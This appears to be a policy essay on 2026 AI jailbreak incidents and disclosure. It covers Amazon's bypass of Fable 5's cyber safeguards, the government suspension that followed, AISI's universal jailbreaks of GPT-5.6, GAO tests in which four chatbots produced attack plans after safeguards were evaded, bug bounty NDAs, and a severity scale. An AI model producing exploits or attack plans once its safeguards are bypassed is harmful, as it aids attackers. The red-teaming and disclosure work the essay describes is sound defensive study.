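Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's reason for testing the model is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon would say only that governments often consult it about security risks.

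People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that what followed was almost an accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

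Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, and cited a "national security threat" without explaining it. Both accounts may be true, if the morning's calls were requests and the 1 p.m. call was the ultimatum. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the bypass was narrow. Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

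At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. President Trump had approved the decision, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access to both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

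Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had wanted to block Fable for Americans too, and had chosen export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off. Before sending the letter that day, officials had asked Anthropic to switch them off, which supports this argument.

About a day passed between Jassy's call and the order. Even the Jeep recall of 2015 had taken three days.

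### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI "czar", set out the government's case on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the safeguards that separate Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls only after Amodei refused. Sacks said the bypass gave people the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

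He also pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. This was a fair point, because a company that has spent months warning officials about a model should expect them to be alarmed when somebody gets round its safeguards in the first week.

Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It warned that withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had initially held that this was "not a real issue". Both statements could be true, because a company that sees no real problem may offer to discuss it and still decline to withdraw its product.

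Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had omitted from its 12 June statement. All eight other models it tested could also write that code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

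These results are strong evidence that Amazon had not demonstrated any danger peculiar to Fable. They are weaker evidence about what other people might have done with the technique, because a task that even a small model can do cannot measure how much more a powerful model could do. Measuring that would require trying the technique on hard, unknown flaws and comparing Fable with the weaker models. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed no Mythos-level abilities and had reached only the probably harmless requests in the classifiers' safety margin, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in the report.

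Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, to read Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) described her conclusions in *Fortune*. Moussouris thought the researchers had shown Fable doing ordinary defensive work. Anyone who repairs a flaw must find it first, so a model that helps with repairs inevitably produces information an attacker could use. She concluded that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders.

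Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said he had also reviewed the research. He said it had "some valid findings" but, as TechSpot quotes him, "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this". About 100 security professionals signed an open letter he organised, which asked the government to lift the controls.

Moussouris is an experienced judge of such reports, but Anthropic had picked her. She told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The administration objected to her because it regarded her as a "radical Democrat", and it did not help that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom Trump had dismissed, endorsed her analysis. Because the public could not read the report, much of the argument was about whose interpretation of it to believe.

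According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials also insisted that Anthropic give Fable guardrails that nobody could bypass. AISI had jailbroken every system it tested, so probably no developer could have met that demand, and Anthropic had never claimed that its guardrails were impossible to bypass. One source close to the administration's thinking told Axios that if this proved impossible, an "attitude fix" might do, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". This suggests that some officials objected to Anthropic's dismissive response at least as much as to the flaw.

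### The legal basis and its critics

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

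In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible". The clearest candidate for control was the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including people the company might need to fix the problem. Rozenshtein thought the government could perhaps treat dangerous answers as controlled technology instead, but he doubted that using a model over the internet was an export at all. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

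Rozenshtein wrote before the letter was public. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the text harder to defend. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a specified group of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable would serve. It also restricted the models themselves, which made it difficult to argue that only certain answers were the export.

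The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. If answers let somebody copy the model, then giving access is a little like handing over the technology, and Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese companies distill its models. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from one to something like its original code. It is hard to see why the remote chance of copying a model from its answers should matter more.

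Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with constitutional protection of speech. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

The R Street Institute criticized the order, noting that it would not have stopped an American from putting questions to Fable and forwarding the answers abroad. Transformer accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objected that the government made this decision without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

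French and British politicians took the order as proof that their countries depended on technology that Washington could switch off overnight. The administration was running a programme to promote exports of American AI at the time. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*) that the order had made the strategy behind the programme irrelevant. A White House spokesperson defended the order as part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security.

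### Other explanations for the order

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this easy to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Ball wrote on X that he could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare" against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. A White House official also denied a connection with the Pentagon dispute, but said Anthropic had communicated just as badly in both cases.

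The government also took no action against GPT-5.5, although that model could do everything Amazon had reported. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. This policy is coherent, but it makes the underlying model's power the reason for the order. The bypass then matters only as a sign that people might gain access to that power, and Amazon's report did not show anyone doing so.

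Albergotti (2026) reported a further reason in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the matter told him that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. That sounds like a sincere worry, coming a day after Warner's remark about classified systems, but it would also have applied if nobody had found a bypass.

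A mixture of motives fits the evidence better than any single one. The threat of export controls some weeks earlier, and the NSA's reported push for them, suggest that officials had the measure ready and used Amazon's report as the occasion to impose it. Hostility towards Anthropic may explain why they acted so fast and gave so few reasons. It is a weaker explanation for why they lifted the controls after 18 days, since an administration that only wanted to hurt the company could have kept them much longer.

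### The return of Fable 5

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Amodei and Trump were both at the G7 summit in France on Wednesday. On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul said he expected the models back within days, but Fable stayed offline for almost two more weeks. On 21 June, Trump said that after meeting Amodei at the summit, he no longer considered him a threat to national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

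On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by the count in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus returned before Fable 5, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

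Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the few remaining cases, it added, the answers were not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to that one technique, and says nothing about how Fable would resist a different one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but a rough calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that 100 of every million coding requests come from attackers using the technique, and that the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It then stops 99 attackers and about 5,000 honest users:

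99 / (99 + 5,000) ≈ 0.02

so only about 2% of the requests it blocks are malicious. These numbers are invented, but something similar happens whenever attackers are rare, even with an accurate classifier.

The change may not protect anyone from what Amazon found. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. An attacker looking for those flaws would therefore lose little, but a programmer would lose Fable's greater skill at debugging. Moussouris was wrong to think that Anthropic could not block the behaviour, unless "meaningfully" covers this result, but she was right about what would be lost by blocking it. The list of articles by Moussouris includes a 2 July post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

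Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", though the company had a clear incentive to summarize their views favorably. If the summary is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that another part of their department had treated as a threat to national security, and officials accepted much less than a model nobody could jailbreak.

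In return, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, and to lend staff to help with the tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, let them test the remedies, and show them its reports on misuse before publication. It would join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the 2 June order had set up, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work with the government. The company also began working with Amazon and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

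The executive order had made early access voluntary. No law required Anthropic's promises either, but the company made them to resolve a dispute in which the government had just switched off its best products. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Other developers could see what might happen if they refused. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios, and called the outcome a de facto licensing regime.

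### Why a private report moved the government

Pliny's claim became public soon after the release, but no official seems to have cited it as a reason for the order. Sacks mentioned only a trusted partner. Amazon's report, which the public had not seen, led to a shutdown about a day after it reached the Treasury Secretary. In several of the earlier cases, publicity had made officials act. Fiat Chrysler, for example, recalled its Jeeps only after *Wired* published its article.

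This case is weak evidence that private reports persuade regulators better than public ones, because Amazon's report differed from Pliny's posts in several other ways. The report concerned the ability that officials feared most, while Pliny's screenshots ranged from cybersecurity to explosives and psychological manipulation. Amazon had also tested Mythos for months as one of Anthropic's first partners. Its chief executive could discuss the finding with the Treasury Secretary on the day he first mentioned it, and a pseudonymous hacker would not have that access.

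Amazon also had a good deal to lose, because it was one of Anthropic's largest investors and had put in at least $13 billion. An official therefore had less reason to suspect it of exaggerating than to suspect MedSec, which had stood to profit from its report on St. Jude's pacemakers. Amazon's willingness to report the problem despite its stake is good evidence that its researchers had found a bypass, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the bypass was, which the two sides disagreed about.

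The channel may also have mattered because it limited outside checking. When researchers publish a finding, other specialists can test it on rival models and say within hours whether it is new. Officials who learned of Amazon's report by telephone on Thursday had at most a day before they acted, and most of the experts' comparisons with weaker models became public after the order. Full disclosure would also have helped attackers, but sending the report to CAISI or AISI for a day or two might have settled whether Fable was doing anything unusual.

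The public claims may still have had an effect. At least five other companies called officials, and they may have seen Pliny's posts or had findings of their own. Officials who had read that Fable was jailbroken on its first day may have found Amazon's report easier to believe. One source told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". If so, the same report about a company that officials trusted more might have led to a patch instead of a suspension.

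The episode shows that the government relied on its opinion of people when it had no time to examine the product. Downer found that the Federal Aviation Administration did the same, judging aircraft partly by judging their makers. In this case, officials believed Amazon and thought Anthropic was "overly confident" and not serious enough. Having to withdraw its covert limits on Fable in the same week had not helped Anthropic's credibility.

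The speed of the order may also affect what companies report in future. Amazon began coordinated disclosure in the usual way, by telling Anthropic first, but officials acted before the two companies had agreed on a remedy. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. People who find flaws may also hesitate to report them if a report meant to get a flaw fixed can cause all users to lose access to the product. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched", while others regretted never having used Fable 5.

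## Government tests and reporting rules, July to December 2026

On 9 July 2026, eight days after Fable 5 returned, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models generally available. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing so far. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acted as an agent to find software flaws and write exploits. AISI often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable. The government had forced Fable 5 offline even though Amazon had shown much less about that model.

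### Why GPT-5.6 stayed on sale

OpenAI gave AISI help that a criminal would not get: the exact wording of the rules that its safety monitor enforces, the monitor's reasoning, and immediate notice of how the classifiers had labelled each request. An outsider would probably have needed much longer, which may help explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, that month.

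OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works only once, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting any one harmful request past the safeguards and needs ten in a row to succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all ten through is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because a technique that works on the first request will probably work on the next nine. AISI had therefore found the kind of jailbreak that OpenAI most wanted to prevent.

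Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks AISI had reported. Its tests of the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search give some idea of what such work can achieve. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. That result covers only one attack, and OpenAI reported in its card that AISI expected further red-teaming to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

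OpenAI called these safeguards its "most robust yet" and said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The increase shows that the safeguards were stricter, but not that they were ten times harder to jailbreak. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the extra blocking affected harmless users.

AISI had also jailbroken Fable 5 before its release. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. CNAS does not call this jailbreak universal, so Anthropic could still say at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one. Even so, the government's treatment of the two models differed more than AISI's results for them did.

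| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that reached the public debate | Amazon's bypass | AISI's universal cyber jailbreaks |
| Who disclosed it | Amazon, to the White House | OpenAI, in its system card |
| When the developer blocked the reported technique | After the suspension | Before general release |
| How the government limited access | An order, three days after release | A request, before general release |

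The last difference may matter most. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company kept testing the safeguards during this preview, so officials had time to raise objections while few people could use the model. With Fable 5, officials first heard of Amazon's bypass when the model was already on sale worldwide, and they believed Anthropic was not taking the bypass seriously.

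OpenAI's openness cannot fully explain the milder response, since Anthropic had also published AISI's result. Officials may also have thought GPT-5.6 less dangerous than a Mythos-class model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. Two cases are too few to separate these causes. The seriousness of the jailbreaks is the least likely explanation, because the more serious finding led to the milder response.

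### GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran its own tests in spring 2026. It finished its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), on 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November. The report covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular AI platforms that April according to usage statistics. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

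All four produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards reacted each time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which few jailbreak tests do, and judged the plans feasible.

GAO found that the information was not new. It saw the danger in the platforms assembling it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO's summary does not mention anyone attempting the same task without AI, so this comparison seems to be a judgement rather than a measurement.

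The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, reports that GAO tested each platform only once and said its sample was not statistically significant. One success is weak evidence about a single platform, because a chatbot that gives way to only one such investigation in five could still have failed its only test. GAO's success on all four platforms is better evidence about the group. If every platform had the same chance *p* of giving way, and the tests were independent, the probability of four successes would be *p*⁴, which is below 5% whenever *p* is below about 0.47. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that these chatbots usually withstand a day's effort by a capable investigator.

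The Stochastic Parrot also found that journalists disagreed about how to describe the result. GAO's written report describes safeguards that activated before investigators circumvented them, while GAO's Kevin Walsh said they "failed". Both descriptions are accurate. A refusal may deter someone who is merely curious, but a delay of less than 12 hours would hardly matter to someone planning a mass killing.

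GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan. This matters less than the anonymity at DEF CON in 2023 or in AISI's first report, because GAO named all four platforms and got past the safeguards on all of them. However, the tests provide little evidence about the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise most, which focus on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The tests covered bombs and physical attacks on the grid, and GAO ran them before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out.

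Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving safety, without disputing the findings or promising specific changes. On 30 October, after GAO had completed its report but before the report's release, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT would say about violence and weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. The timing is consistent with a response to GAO but does not establish one without other evidence. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate had given OpenAI a similar reason to act in March.

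GAO can advise Congress but cannot restrict a product. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) led with a warning from Senator Maggie Hassan that bad actors could misuse AI. Election officials in California and Virginia had been able to withdraw voting machines after their own tests, but no American agency had a similar power designed for chatbots.

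### The FTC, the White House accord and the Paris Call

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law and can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the commission had confirmed it opened an inquiry into both companies that summer. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could lead the company to change how it designs its models.

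Documents about safeguards would probably include reports of jailbreaks, but no published document appears to name a jailbreak as the reason for the inquiry. If jailbreaks do come up, they will matter mainly as evidence of whether the companies misled their customers. One convincing demonstration would be evidence against a company that said its model could not help with hacking, but not against one that truthfully said its testers had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. The inquiry therefore gives companies a reason to make narrower claims, which are more accurate but harder for ordinary customers to interpret.

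On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

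An auditor could check whether a company records the jailbreaks people report, how quickly it blocks them, and whether its system cards match its test results. Outsiders have never been able to check these things, which reflect a company's honesty as much as its competence. But the company will choose and presumably pay the auditor. No published information links the audits to a particular jailbreak, though all six companies had seen what happened to Anthropic in June.

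The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has an even weaker connection to jailbreak disclosures. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A dangerous jailbreak might count as a serious incident, but there seems to be no evidence that one prompted the agreement.

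The best-documented effect of a jailbreak on policy in 2026 is still the promises Anthropic made to end the suspension of Fable 5. Jailbreaks may have caused other policy changes, but people tend to credit the most famous recent event with whatever happens next. The White House was already developing its voluntary pre-release testing programme when the Fable dispute began. Nobody can block a jailbreak in a downloadable model after its release, but according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, officials told companies that the programme would leave out models that anyone can download.

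### Where an outsider can report a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak has usually broken the developer's terms of use by looking for it. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter about this problem, alongside *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Shayne Longpre and co-authors. The signatories asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts if they test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules.

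More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that existing promises of this kind may still not protect jailbreakers, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and FAR.AI tests models for several developers, so they know the system well but have an interest in changing it.

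OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Accepted applicants get free access to a model for testing but must sign an NDA. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic grades the reports by an internal rubric and at its own discretion. OpenAI's NDA also covers prompts, answers and findings, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

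There is a reasonable argument for keeping a jailbreak method secret even after a fix. Similar jailbreaks may still work, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6, so publishing the old prompt could help somebody find a new one. But that is no reason to stop a tester from saying that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took three weeks to block it. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report for Anthropic, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

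These NDAs also make it unclear whether a tester may warn a second company when the same jailbreak works on its model. This matters in practice because the automated attacks of 2023 worked on more than one company's chatbot. A tester who follows the strictest reading of an NDA could leave several other models vulnerable.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* is a public form for universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they say that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons. Their complaint is better supported by Barton-Cooper's experience with the maker of Grok, now called SpaceXAI. In October 2025 he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated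 reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason companies don't respond, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence.

### Google's objection and Anthropic's open programme

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a programme built around individual flaws unsuitable because correcting a model's behaviour "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products instead. OpenAI gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty in 2023.

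Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Events that summer partly support them. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique almost completely within about two weeks, and OpenAI stopped its own best attack. But Google is right about the longer term, since neither company made its model resistant to jailbreaks in general. Even a report that leads only to a quick repair is useful, because it takes a working technique away from attackers.

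The feedback buttons are a poor substitute. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. The method is the main part of a universal jailbreak report. Without it, Google could correct the one marked answer and leave the jailbreak working.

Anthropic took a different approach for cyber jailbreaks after the suspension. When it announced Fable 5's return, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, and said it was forming a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Software companies had accepted much the same form of coordinated disclosure by the early 2000s. However, the programme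 pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Anthropic thus has one set of rules for cyber jailbreaks and a much more secretive one for biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because Anthropic needed to show the government that it had a credible process for the kind of jailbreak that had caused the trouble. The timing supports their explanation. There may also be a better reason, since a leaked biological answer could do harm for much longer. Defenders can often repair software after learning how an attack works, but nobody can quickly protect a population against a new disease.

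### Scoring a jailbreak

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it was writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores:

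- Capability gain measures how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth measures how many different targets and tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain it.

The assessor adds the scores to get an initial level (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic can raise this level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

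In an invented example, a jailbreak gets a model to write working attacks on many kinds of business software. Existing tools can do part of the job, so the capability gain is 2 out of 4. For simplicity, the other scores here use the same scale. The technique works on most of the programs the finders tried (3) and usually succeeds within a few attempts (3). The finders needed months of specialist work and told only the developer, so discoverability is 0. The table shows how the jailbreak's score would change if somebody posted the technique online, and again if ordinary tools could later do the same job.

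| | Reported privately | Posted online | Ordinary tools catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Result | 8 points | 12 points | CJS-0 |

The 8 points would probably put the jailbreak somewhere in the middle of the scale. Publication raises the total by half without changing the model, and brings the jailbreak closer to one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack.

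The last column follows an example in the draft, in which a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model will score as less severe.

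The rule also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable dispute. Anthropic had argued that Amazon's finding was minor because weaker models could do the same, and its scale makes that argument decisive. Amazon helped to draft the scale, which is somewhat reassuring, and officials should ask what a jailbreak adds to existing dangers. But it would be better if somebody other than the developer chose the tools for the comparison.

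Adding the scores can also rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. On the same simplified scale, a well-known trick that helps only beginners could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret technique that gives experts a severe new capability might score 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10. Anthropic can raise the second technique's level but can't lower the first's, because the calculated level is a minimum.

CNAS proposed a rival scheme in June, also with four parts. Three cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could reproduce it. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, although it was a large part of why AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were more worrying than a screenshot of one bad answer.

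### Who should receive the reports

A common scale would help less if each company graded only the jailbreaks found in its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a motive to grade a successful attack as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to accept reports all year, grade them, and warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited delay for repairs, it would help the finders publish and pay them from a fund the developers provide. It would also publish the number and severity of jailbreaks found in each model and how long the fixes took.

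CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and decide how to disclose it safely. This process might have prevented much of the argument about Fable 5, because officials would have had the comparison with weaker models before issuing any orders.

An independent body would probably hear from more people, since some finders may fear that a report to the government will lead to another suspension. A government body could act faster and could use classified information about what attackers are trying to do. Either body would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence agencies would want to steal.

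In July, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and dependent on companies choosing to take part. CERT/CC puts pressure on software vendors by setting deadlines for publication, but it is less clear what it could safely publish about a jailbreak that still works.

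### What secrecy protects

The prompts are the most dangerous part of a jailbreak to publish, because anyone can copy them. Knowing that a jailbreak exists helps an attacker much less, especially since AISI has broken every system it has tested. OpenAI's account of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 shows that a company can disclose jailbreaks without publishing the prompts. OpenAI reported that the jailbreaks were universal, that AISI often needed only hours to find them, and that AISI expected to find more, but it did not reveal how to make one.

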